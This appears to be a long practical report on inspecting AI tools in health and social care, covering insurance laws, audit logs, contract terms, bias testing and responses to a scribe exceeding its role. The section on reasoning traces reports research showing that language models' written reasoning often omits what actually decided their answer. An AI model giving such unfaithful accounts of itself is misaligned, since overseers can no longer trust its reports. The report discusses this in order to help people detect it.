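| Texas (SB 815) | 2025 | Commissioner may audit and inspect |
| Washington (SB 5395) | 2026 | Commissioner may audit, and receives the yearly share of denials that AI aided |
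| Utah (SB 319) | 2026 | Disclosure that the insurer uses AI |
| Colorado (HB 26-1139) | 2026 | Audit logs that the insurer must keep, and a written account of the tool's role |

The Maryland and Texas entries come from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and the Washington and Utah entries come from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) notes that in Texas software may not make a denial, even partly. Inspection matters particularly there because an insurer could break that rule without any patient being able to tell.

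Colorado's law is the most interesting for role expansion. From 1 January 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires insurers to keep "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records". Insurers must also tell the state in writing which review functions the tool will perform, at which points, and whether a person must approve a denial. This disclosure amounts to a role statement filed with a regulator, so logs showing the tool running at an undeclared point would be evidence that it was used outside its declared role. But the law sets no retention period for the logs, and it doesn't expressly require an insurer to file a new disclosure when the tool's role changes.

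Laws in other states are more modest. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists laws in Alabama, Georgia and Iowa that mainly stop AI from being the sole basis for certain coverage decisions. An Oklahoma bill that would let the commissioner audit such tools at any time was still pending in July. The federal government may also resist state laws. *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (KFF Health News) reports that President Trump wants to limit what states can do.

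#### Oversight that has taken place

US state insurance regulators have started to use a common set of questions about AI. Their association, NAIC (2026), began piloting its AI evaluation tool in March, as part of examinations and more general inquiries. NAIC reports that most pilot states chose between one and ten companies, and that life and property insurers outnumbered health insurers. The first set of questions covers how a company uses AI across its business. This is a start, but an insurer that does not know its tool is doing more than it was meant to will give a wrong answer in good faith. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that insurers' trade groups complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators and compulsory for companies, though an inspection that companies could refuse seems unlikely to work.

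The best-documented case of a public body checking AI companies' work comes from Medicare. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to assess doctors' requests for prior approval of certain treatments. CMS collected data on the companies' speed and decisions, and required one of them, Virtix Health, to submit a corrective action plan for missing a 72-hour limit (Parker Poe, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews*, 2026).

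The public knows the details because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the records. One records request had gone unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, another company CMS had hired to judge requests, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. A doctor in Ohio had no way to know that requests would be approved without review.

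The records also include a good example of what a log of human review can reveal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%, so their review was plainly not a formality. The figures don't show whether the AI's own approvals were correct.

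CMS got this information largely as a customer, by requiring the companies it had hired to report it. The case also shows that a customer's sanctions can be weak. The companies earn money from requests they deny, and EFF found that poor quality scores reduce their payment rates by only 5–10%. EFF adds that little is known about the AI systems, so CMS seems to have inspected the companies' results much more than their software.

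### The US label that is about to disappear

American hospitals have had a source of information that English care organisations lack. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes, such as a sepsis alert. These "source attributes", also known as a model card, include the tool's intended use, who paid for it, its training data, how well it performs and its known risks.

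The model card requirement remains in force only until 28 December, Nonalgorithmic reports, under a rule finalised on 26 October 2026 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. Developers will also lose their federal duty to manage the tools' risks, which included monitoring for drift, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC first proposed scrapping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, as the California Attorney General (2026) noted in a letter about the model cards. The final rule removes only 14 outright, but it still drops the model card requirement.

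ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true but mostly irrelevant, because the committee that decides whether to buy a tool might read the card. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal. The argument about safety is weak because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

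The card also gives a hospital a dated statement of intended use, which it can compare with current use to see whether the tool's role has expanded. Hospitals can still download and file the current cards, which would take an afternoon. Nonalgorithmic advises them to then put the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and require a new set with every model update.

### What a patient can obtain

The man the social worker visited can ask the council for a copy of his personal data. Under UK GDPR he should normally get it within a month, free. The transcript and the scribe's first draft are both about him, so the request covers them if they still exist. If the supplier deletes transcripts after a week and he asks after two, he gets only the signed note. He can make the request without knowing that the council used a scribe, but then he is unlikely to ask for the draft.

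It is less clear whether he can also see the log. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. A man who was both an employee and a customer of the bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data, and asked who they were, when they had looked and why. The Court held that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of the searches. He could have the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and then only with regard for the employees' own rights.

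Although the ruling was about people opening a file, the Court based it on the general right to information about the processing of one's data, and running a scribe on a man's conversation is also processing. He therefore has a fair argument that he is entitled to the date and purpose of each run. To show that the tool had changed, he would also need the release number and the supplier's standing instructions, but he would have trouble getting those because they are not about him. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

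The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on health records, will let patients see who opened their electronic records, when, and which data they viewed. This right starts in March 2029 with patient summaries and prescriptions, and the information must stay available for at least three years. The right covers access through the services that health professionals use to view records, so it would show patients the access log but not that a scribe had drafted the summary.

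In the United States, a final health privacy rule gives providers 15 days to answer patients' requests for their records (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). A faster answer doesn't help patients inspect a hospital's AI event log if the hospital has arranged the log so that it falls outside the records they may see.

None of these routes clearly gives a patient the whole AI event log. But a patient's request can reveal a draft that differs from the signed note, which is useful evidence for a complaint to a body that can see the rest of the log.

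### Terms to put in the contract

Data protection law requires a supplier that handles personal data on a care organisation's behalf to provide the information needed to show that it complies with the law, and to allow audits and inspections by the organisation or its auditor. The organisation can use these rights to information and inspection to ask where the transcripts go and who can read them. They are a poor basis for testing whether the summaries are accurate or whether a new feature exceeds the approved role, so the contract has to cover those tests.

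Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, recommend terms that let a hospital keep reviewing a tool after buying it. The terms include notice of material changes, access to version histories, audit logs and validation evidence, and audits by independent reviewers. They would also let the buyer pause the tool, return to an earlier version where feasible, and move to another supplier. Nobody has evaluated these proposals, but they match the points at which inspections tend to fail. The middle column below lists more specific demands based on them.

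| Term | What to ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log export | A monthly file with one row per run, run numbers and universal time, at no extra charge | The supplier sends 400 pages of PDF that nobody can sort |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for a new model, instruction or feature, and new features switched off on arrival | A new heading appears and staff like it before anyone has considered it |
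| The version in use | A test account with the same release, template and settings as the live one | The council tests a demonstration copy |
| Testing | Staged conversations at any time, an independent tester if wanted, and freedom to share results with regulators and other buyers | Standard terms forbid the council to publish what it found |
| Subcontractors | A current list, and the same duties for each of them | The log stops where another company's model begins |
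| After the contract ends | A full export before deletion, and help with inquiries for 15 months | A client complains in May about a tool that the council dropped in March |

Urgent security fixes need an exception from the notice period, with an explanation afterwards, as Liu and Liu also suggest. Otherwise the supplier must either leave a vulnerability unpatched for 30 days or break the contract.

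The clause on subcontractors is hard to get because many suppliers rent a language model from a much larger company, which may replace or retire a version on its own schedule. A scribe company with 20 employees can't promise to keep running a model it doesn't own, but it can promise to pass on every notice within two working days of receiving it and to record which model answered each request.

When a contract ends, data protection law requires the supplier to delete or return personal data, whichever the customer chooses. A council that chooses deletion because it seems more private also destroys its audit evidence. Monthly exports avoid this problem, and they help if the supplier goes bankrupt and can no longer provide the records.

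### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers' usual objection is that inspection would expose trade secrets, and this is sometimes legitimate. A scribe's standing instructions may be most of what distinguishes it from a competitor that uses the same model. A supplier with 200 customers can't send the instructions to them all and expect them to stay secret. But the instructions can also contain the line that makes the scribe suggest services, so the council still needs to see them.

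The supplier and the council can compromise in several ways. The supplier can show the instructions on a screen during a meeting, without handing out copies, and log a fingerprint of them so that the council can tell when they have changed and ask for another meeting. An independent auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement and report only whether they include anything beyond a request for a summary. Liu and Liu likewise think that access should be sufficient for oversight but need not include unrestricted source code. Most of the time a buyer can test the tool's behaviour without seeing the supplier's secrets.

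Under EU law, a company can no longer refuse even an individual's request for information simply by claiming trade secrets. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, a woman had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. If the company believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to submit it to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to the information against the company's interest in secrecy. A purchase contract could copy this by naming a neutral expert to decide what the buyer may see.

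Security is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. Someone who knows an AI scribe's exact instructions may be able to trick it more easily, and each extra administrator account is another that attackers could compromise. Neither risk is a reason to withhold logs or refuse a test account that is separate from live records.

Suppliers also object that their logs contain other customers' data. They should be able to filter the logs by customer, as they already do for billing. If a supplier really can't separate one council's transcripts from another's, that is an important weakness in the product.

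Suppliers could object more strongly on grounds of cost. If two hundred customers each wanted a day of testing, it would take up most of an engineer's year. One independent audit that all of them can read is much cheaper, but the auditor would test the product with standard settings, and a council's problems may well come from its own template. The reasonable compromise is for customers to accept the shared audit of the product and keep the right to test their own configurations.

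### What a small care home can do

A home with 30 residents has little chance of changing a supplier's contract. If the supplier refuses the terms that matter most, Liu and Liu advise an organisation to document the gap and restrict or decline the use. A home could, for example, buy the sensors to supplement its night rounds without reducing the rounds.

Forty homes have more bargaining power if they buy together through a council or a care association. They can use one contract template and share the fee for one independent test. If the test costs £8,000, each home pays £200. Liu and Liu recommend pooled procurement expertise and shared templates for smaller organisations, but insist that each remains responsible for its own decision. A shared test doesn't cover conditions specific to each building, such as thick walls and a bad wireless signal.

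Pooling the records may be worth more than the discount. Suppose the sensors miss about three falls a year in each home, and a software update doubles that. A single home would go from one missed fall every four months to one every two, and nobody would notice for a long time. Across forty homes, the monthly count would rise from about 10 to about 20. An alert set at 20, roughly three standard deviations above the normal count, would go off in the first month a little more than half the time. For this to work, each home would have to count missed falls the same way and report them even when the number is embarrassing.

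Registries can spare homes some of the paperwork. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers holds their supporting evidence in one place, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that the entries are complete and does not endorse any of the products. A registry for care homes could also let members add their own test results for a product, with the date and version number.

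## Inspecting the tool itself

Suppose the council has the contract terms it wanted, and its inspector has a login, a folder of documents and two days to inspect the tool. She should start with the steps that need the least access. These take little effort, are sometimes enough to find the fault, and give her better reasons to ask for more access.

| Step | What she needs | What it can reveal that a log cannot |
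|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | The supplier's manuals, test reports and design notes | What the tool was built to predict, and whom nobody tested it on |
| Compare live settings with the approved role | An ordinary login and a view of the administrator's screen | Powers that are switched on but that nobody has used yet |
| Replay logged cases | Saved inputs and the same version of the tool | Whether a recorded output was typical or a fluke |
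| Run paired tests | A test account | What the tool would have produced for the same person with one fact changed |
| Examine the data and the target | Training records, or a sample of them | Whether the tool accurately predicts the wrong thing |
| Read the code | The source code, and someone who understands it | A rule that affects everybody, so that no single case looks odd |

### Documents and live settings

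*Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 72 guidance documents for people who build and run such models. The guidance describes openness as letting outsiders inspect the study design, the choice of data, the analysis scripts and the model in enough detail to reproduce the work. It covers data preparation, model building and validation well, but gives less detail on writing the software, measuring the effect on care and running the tool day to day. A supplier that followed it faithfully could provide a long validation report but almost nothing on how its programmers turned the model into a product, so inspectors should ask for that information specifically.

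To check the settings, she logs in to the live system as an ordinary social worker would and opens every menu. She then compares the administrator's screen with the role statement, field by field. If the statement rules out access to earlier case notes but the switch for it is on, she has a finding, even if no draft has ever used an old note. She should also run one invented conversation through both the live system and her test account. If only the live draft has a sixth heading, the two differ, and she can't learn much from the test account about the tool that staff use.

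### Replaying a logged case

A replay runs an input from the log through the same version of the tool again and compares the outputs. Suppose the man from the home visit told the social worker that he had fallen in the bathroom, but the signed note doesn't mention it. He falls again in the autumn and his daughter complains. The log shows that the 11:01 draft didn't mention the fall either, so the social worker did not delete it. But the log can't show whether the scribe often leaves out falls or did so once.

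The inspector retrieves the transcript, the template and that day's standing instructions, and has the supplier run them 20 times on the old release. She needs the repeats because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one transcript can produce many different drafts. She then does the same on the current release. These results are invented:

| Version | Drafts that leave out the fall | Plausible range for the true rate |
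|---|---|---|
| The one used for the visit | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% |
| The one in use now | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |

The old version tended to leave out the fall, so someone should now check the other notes it drafted for missing falls. If the supplier had already retired the old version, the inspector would have only the bottom row and would probably attribute the omission to bad luck.

A single rerun could mislead her as well. At these rates, the old version would include the fall a little more than half the time, and a supplier could present one good draft as proof that the tool works. Suppliers can turn the randomness down to make replays easier to compare, but if the live scribe runs with the randomness on, such a replay tests something slightly different from what staff use. Even with the randomness off, hosted models can vary a little because of how the supplier's computers divide up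 the calculations.

For any of this to work, somebody must have kept:

- the exact input, including the audio if the mistake may lie in the transcription;
- the template, the supplier's standing instructions and anything the user typed;
- whatever the tool retrieved from other systems, as it stood on the day;
- the model's version and its randomness settings;
- a copy of that version that still runs.

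A fingerprint of the standing instructions is not enough, because nobody can reconstruct lost instructions from it.

The working copy is the hardest to get. The supplier or the council can keep the file if the scribe uses a model that anyone can download, but not if the supplier rents its model from a larger company. In that case, the best substitute is to run a fixed set of cases through the old version before it is withdrawn. Running 30 staged transcripts 20 times each would produce 600 drafts to keep on file. These would show how often the old version left out a fall, though not what happened to a particular client.

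### Changing one fact about the person

A paired test runs the same case twice with a single fact altered. If the outputs differ consistently, that fact is the reason.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested four models using real English records. The records were a London council's notes on 3,046 older people, and Rickman used the passage where a social worker describes the person's needs. Rickman removed texts that would stop making sense if the person's gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and had Meta's Llama 3 write a version of each remaining text with the gender swapped. Rickman also dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs. The four models summarised both versions of each text at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

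Google's Gemma treated men and women differently. The table gives the number of times certain words appeared in its summaries.

| In Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

Gemma listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for one man who went into hospital after a fall, but wrote of "subsequent health complications" for the woman with the same notes. Rickman checked whether the model was inventing illnesses for men by searching for 54 medical terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. The search found 18 cases in nearly 1.6 million opportunities across all four models, so the gap came mostly from details left out of the women's summaries. Llama 3 showed no significant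 difference on any measure.

The overall gap in words about physical health is only about 5%. The differences in single words are more worrying, because a manager skimming a waiting list may well act on "complex" or "disabled". Rickman did not measure whether any woman would have received less care. Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024 and the other two models from 2019. None was a finished scribe of the kind a council buys, and the texts were no longer than 500 words. Llama 3's clean result may not carry over to other text, as Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material.

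Rickman tried three programs for grading how positive a text sounds. One gave different scores to paired notes that were identical except for gender, so it had to be left out. Anyone who uses software to compare such pairs, including inspectors, should test that software first.

Even a perfect event log would not have exposed the gender bias in Gemma's summaries. Each person is logged with one gender, so there is no summary of the same person with the gender changed to compare against. An analyst could notice that the word "disabled" appears more often in men's notes, but the men receiving care from the council might really be more disabled. The log can still supply realistic transcripts for the gender-swap test.

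A council could run a small version of this test on its own scribe. Suppose it finds 40 pairs in which only one of the two drafts mentions a particular need, and in 30 of them that draft is the man's. If the differences were random, the pairs would tend to split evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tries. The same design works for age or a diagnosis. To test accents, the council would need actors reading the same script.

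The evidence that these tests are worth running is fairly strong. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias reported it, though researchers who find nothing may be less likely to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study of social workers cited the difference between men's and women's summaries as a risk of AI scribes. According to Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026), the Institute wants councils to be required to declare the tools under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard. Inspectors could then see from the public entries which councils use a product, but someone would still have to run the paired tests.

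### What the tool was built to predict

The model in Rickman's study performed its task unevenly. A tool can also perform well at the wrong task, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They examined a commercial score that US health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. Comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

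The score predicted what a patient's care would cost, but the health systems used it to measure how much help the patient needed. Suppose two women have equally severe heart failure and diabetes. One sees her specialists regularly and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and can't get time off work, so her care costs $7,000. A tool that predicts both figures perfectly will rate the second woman as needing less help. Black patients were more often in her position because they had less access to care.

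The tool would have passed the usual accuracy checks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, points out that it predicted costs equally well for both groups. A perfect event log would also have shown no problem if it recorded the next year's spending as the outcome, because the forecasts would have matched the bills. If the log had also included each patient's illnesses and race, a reviewer could have found the fault, but only if they thought to compare the scores with illness.

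An inspector could have raised the question after ten minutes with the documents, if they stated plainly that the tool forecasts cost. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives inspectors a question to ask about any score: is the prediction target a fair stand-in for what patients need? In social care, they might ask whether a "need" score was trained on the hours of care people received in the past. If it was, the score will reflect the council's past decisions to turn people down.

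*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, but cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic centre. Checking a target has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing between possible targets, such as chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs, and a test of it on 1,024 patients' records, about 3% of those available. A hospital that would refuse to release its whole database might agree to release a sample of that size.

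The data can be flawed even when the target is reasonable. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with learning and developmental disabilities. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes what emerged in court. The state had started with only 3,512 people's records and built the formula on the 733 it considered complete and reliable. It knew the formula needed recalculating every year but didn't recalculate it. The judge held that the results were arbitrary enough to be unconstitutional. A log of the budgets would have contained thousands of properly recorded figures without showing that the state had excluded about four-fifths of the records.

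Idaho called the formula a trade secret until the court ordered the state to disclose it. Eppink (2023), the families' lawyer, told the US Senate that even the people who created the system could not explain some of its results, and that the case was still going more than seven years after the families won.

### Reading the code

On 1 January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person should get through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each group had a set number of hours. Brown and colleagues describe how Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. He and others sued, alleging an average cut of 43%,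 according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts.

In a federal trial in 2016, De Liban asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, whether he could sort a person's assessment into a group himself. Fries worked through the answers of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old plaintiff, in effect replaying the algorithm's decision by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that the state had found a mistake in her case and would restore her hours.

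The Markup (2020) reported that the company that supplied the software had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes, and had separately made a coding mistake with cerebral palsy. The two problems lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Fries disputed that the diabetes version was an error, although he told the state that about 19% of the people on the programme had lost out because of it. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) adds that the faults were discovered only during the litigation, after somebody had carefully examined the code and its technical documents. It advises checking the assumptions behind a system separately from the software that implements them, because either can be wrong while the other is sound.

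A perfect event log might have exposed the diabetes fault. It would have named the version in use, and anyone with a record of the version the state had approved could have seen that they differed. The log would also have held all the evidence of the cerebral palsy fault, but a reader would have had to redo the calculation from the published method to find it, because each entry would have correctly recorded a person's answers and the number of hours. De Liban said that of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them on procedural grounds. An appeal covers one person's result, and the officials who heard these appeals could see no more of the code than the people who brought them.

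A paired test would have been quicker than reading the code. The tester enters the same invented person twice, once with cerebral palsy and once without. If the diagnosis is meant to count and the hours don't change, the result needs explaining. The experts at AI Now's workshop thought that earlier testing of outputs could have limited some of the harm in these benefits cases. In Oregon, though, the clearest evidence was in the code. *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes how lawyers investigating sudden cuts to disability services found that the state had written a 30% reduction for everyone into its assessment tool. The tool's log would have shown no outliers, because everyone's hours had shrunk by the same share.

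#### What happened after Arkansas lost

The courts stopped the Arkansas system because of how the state had introduced it, not because of its coding errors. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state had not given people adequate notice of how it set their hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In May 2018 a state court barred the method until the state properly adopted it as a rule, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services website.

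The state brought in a different tool, gave nurses back some discretion and protected some of the most severely disabled people from cuts. But Richardson and colleagues report that the new assessment found about 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, although the eligibility criteria had not changed and their health had not improved. State legislators ordered a review of the system and its contracts.

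Inspecting the code can establish whether a tool follows its rules, but the rules may be the problem. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, compares the home-care eligibility algorithms of four states and Washington, DC, using public records requests and published documents. A person who qualifies in New Jersey might not qualify in Washington. The paper concludes that these algorithms serve budgets more than they measure need, and that talk of accuracy hides a political choice. If this means that accuracy doesn't matter, it goes too far, since a coding error took hours of care away from people who were entitled to them under the state's own rules. But the paper is right that confirming the software works as specified doesn't examine the specification itself.

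Similar disputes have since arisen in other states. In May 2026 the National Health Law Program listed a new lawsuit, *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, over an assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut home care.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many tools store a reason next to each output. A falls score may list "recent fall" and "age over 80", and a language model may write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. MedLog has an optional field for such explanations. Inspectors will be tempted to read them instead of running tests, because they are already recorded in plain English.

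An explanation of a decision can be accurate without revealing a fault in the software. Brown and colleagues explain that the federal court in Arkansas required the state to tell people which answers in their assessment had determined their hours of care, but not to describe exhaustively how the algorithm worked. A letter could therefore list all of a woman's answers correctly even if the software had left her diabetes out of the calculation.

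The reasons a language model gives for an answer may also not be the real ones. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in about 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%, so the reasoning usually left out something that had decided the answer. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were not about patients, so the percentages can't be applied to a scribe or a risk score.

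Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) urge the same caution in medicine. Their review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, covers systems that examine tissue slides step by step, choosing where to look next. They write that visible steps may make it easier to inspect what such a system did, but don't guarantee a faithful account of how it reached its conclusion. They don't estimate how often the account is wrong.

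A hospital can estimate how often its tool's written reasoning omits a fact that affected the recommendation. It can run each case twice, changing one fact, and check whether the reasoning mentions that fact. Suppose it does this for 200 cases and the recommendation changes in 24. If the reasoning mentions the fact in only 5 of the 24, it omits the fact in the other 19, or 79%. Some of the 24 recommendations may have changed by chance, so the hospital should run each version of a case several times.

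Traces are still worth keeping because they can give inspectors leads. If a draft's reasoning refers to a hospital stay in 2023 that nobody mentioned during the visit, the scribe has probably read old case notes, and the inspector knows which permission to check. A trace that doesn't mention old notes is only weak evidence that the scribe didn't read them. The software's own record of which files an agent opened and which systems it contacted is better evidence than the trace, because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself.

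### Where inspection falls short

An inspection covers only the version running that day, so a favourable report may no longer apply once the supplier changes the model. The best remedy is to repeat the most useful tests after every update. The council keeps 30 staged transcripts and 20 gender-swapped pairs for this purpose, and calls the inspector back if the results change. Between updates, it relies on the monthly reading of notes.

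A supplier that knows the inspection date can also prepare for it, by switching off a doubtful feature for the week or tuning the scribe to the conversations it expects. The inspector should therefore choose her own cases, keep some of them back for next time, and run part of the test unannounced through an ordinary live login, with an invented client. She can also compare the drafts from her visit with drafts from the weeks before she gave notice. If only the earlier drafts contain suggested next steps, she should ask what changed.

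Finding people with the right skills is harder for a council than for a large hospital. Few people can read source code, judge a training set and also recognise a poor care assessment. AI Now describes a dispute in Houston over software that rated teachers, in which the supplier let the teachers' expert see the system only under extreme constraints. The expert could not make sense of it, which itself helped the teachers' case. Most care organisations will never pay for such an expert alone, so they will realistically need to share one. An inspector can also do a lot without one. A social worker with a test account could have entered an invented client twice, with a different diagnosis each time, and compared the results.

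No budget is large enough to test everything a general-purpose model can do. A scribe with 4 templates, 10 client groups and 30 possible topics has 1,200 combinations to test, or 24,000 drafts at 20 runs each, and these still wouldn't cover a user who types "and list any risks I missed". It works better to restrict the tool until testing is feasible, by switching off free-text instructions, locking the templates and withholding access to other systems. The inspector can then concentrate on the limits of the approved role, for example by asking the scribe for a recommendation and seeing whether it gives one.

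## Responding when a tool has gone beyond its role

Suppose an inspector asks a hospital's AI scribe for a recommendation, and it suggests a chest X-ray even though its role statement rules out recommendations. The hospital then knows that the tool does something nobody approved, but not when this started, which patients it affected or whether any doctor acted on a suggestion. If the hospital asks the supplier to remove the feature, as it naturally would, and the supplier does so by installing a new release, this may destroy the last working copy of the version that made the suggestions.

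### What to do, and in what order

The hospital should first preserve the records by exporting the event log and the change log, taking screenshots of the administrator's settings, and writing to the supplier to ask it to suspend all deletion and keep the current version running somewhere. This takes an hour or two. If the supplier normally deletes transcripts after a week, the hospital loses another day of evidence for each day it delays. If patients may be in danger now, one person should switch the feature off while another exports the logs.

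Next, the hospital needs at least a rough date for the start of the expansion, because otherwise it may go back to a version that already had the feature. The change log may give the date. If it doesn't, the hospital can look for the first draft that contains a suggestion, or the day the fingerprint of the supplier's instructions changed. When staff have gradually come to rely on a tool, there is no single date, so the hospital has to choose one from its monthly charts. It should choose an early one, since reviewing a few extra weeks is better than missing patients.

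The organisation then restricts as little of the tool as it safely can. Disabling one button is better than withdrawing an AI scribe from every clinic, which would send doctors back to typing with no warning. Some tools are dangerous to switch off. If a care home has cut its night rounds because it trusts its fall sensors, it has to restore the rounds before it restricts or switches off the sensors.

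After that, the hospital finds the people affected and reports what happened. Only then should it decide whether to withdraw the new use permanently or assess it for approval. An approval needs a new role statement, tests of the new task and a new baseline for monitoring. It also needs new wording for patients, because someone who agreed to a note-taker hasn't agreed to a tool that suggests treatment. The approval should apply from the day the hospital gives it, because backdating it would erase the weeks of unapproved use from the record.

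#### Who decides

*Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) encourages every health and social care organisation in Scotland to have a multidisciplinary AI oversight group. The letter, dated 17 August and sent on behalf of the Scottish Government and two local government bodies, allows an existing committee to take this role if it is clear who is responsible and they have the right expertise. It also refers to a draft policy for Scottish councils, under which data ethics boards would review, approve and monitor AI projects, with members of the public where possible.

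The letter treats risk assessment as a continuing job, but it doesn't set out steps for a tool that has gone beyond its role. A committee that meets every six weeks can't respond to a problem the same day, so the organisation should name one person, with a deputy, who can switch off a function immediately without seeking approval. The oversight group should decide whether to switch it back on. The manager who bought the tool can give evidence to the group, but neither that manager nor the team that has come to like the feature should have the casting vote.

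### Looking back through 11,000 notes

Suppose the suggestion feature was live for 11 weeks, the scribe drafts 1,000 notes a week, and 3% of drafts carried a suggestion. The number of records to review is

11 × 1,000 × 0.03 = 330.

The hospital would probably get the 3% from a sample. If reviewers found 9 suggestions in 300 drafts, the true share could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%, or about 150 to 620 records. That is precise enough to decide how many reviewers to assign. To find the affected patients, somebody has to search all 11,000 drafts for wording such as "consider" or "recommend", then read a sample of the remaining drafts to check for suggestions the search missed.

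How well any of this works depends on what the hospital logged months earlier.

| What the log kept | What the hospital can work out | Records to review |
|---|---|---|
| Version and output | Which drafts carried a suggestion, and which release produced them | About 330 |
| Output only | Which drafts carried a suggestion, but not which change caused it | About 330 |
| Version only | Which weeks to check, but not which drafts | 11,000 |
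| Neither | Almost nothing | Unknown |

If the hospital kept the tool's outputs but didn't record its version, it can still date the change accurately by finding the first suggestion. At 200 notes a day, the chance that the feature produced no suggestions on its first day is about 0.2%. But the hospital can't tell whether a release, a setting or a template caused the change, so it can't be sure that going back to an older release will help.

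If the audit trail recorded only the AI scribe's software version, reviewers have to read the signed notes from all 11 weeks. At five minutes per note, this takes 917 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work for one person. Even then, they often couldn't tell whether a piece of advice came from the scribe or the doctor.

With neither, the hospital has to guess both the number of weeks and the share of drafts. If the feature was live for between 4 and 26 weeks, and between 1% and 5% of drafts carried a suggestion, then between 40 and 1,300 records are affected, and nobody can tell which ones. The hospital may then have to choose whether to notify thousands of patients, most of them unaffected, or nobody.

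#### Sorting the 330

Some records need more urgent attention than others. Suppose doctors deleted the suggestion from 150 drafts and left it in 180, and 45 of those 180 patients then had a matching test, referral or new prescription. Reviewers should start with those 45, checking prescriptions before tests. The 150 drafts with deleted suggestions come last, although a doctor can delete a suggestion and still order the X-ray it proposed. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 330 drafts takes 55 hours.

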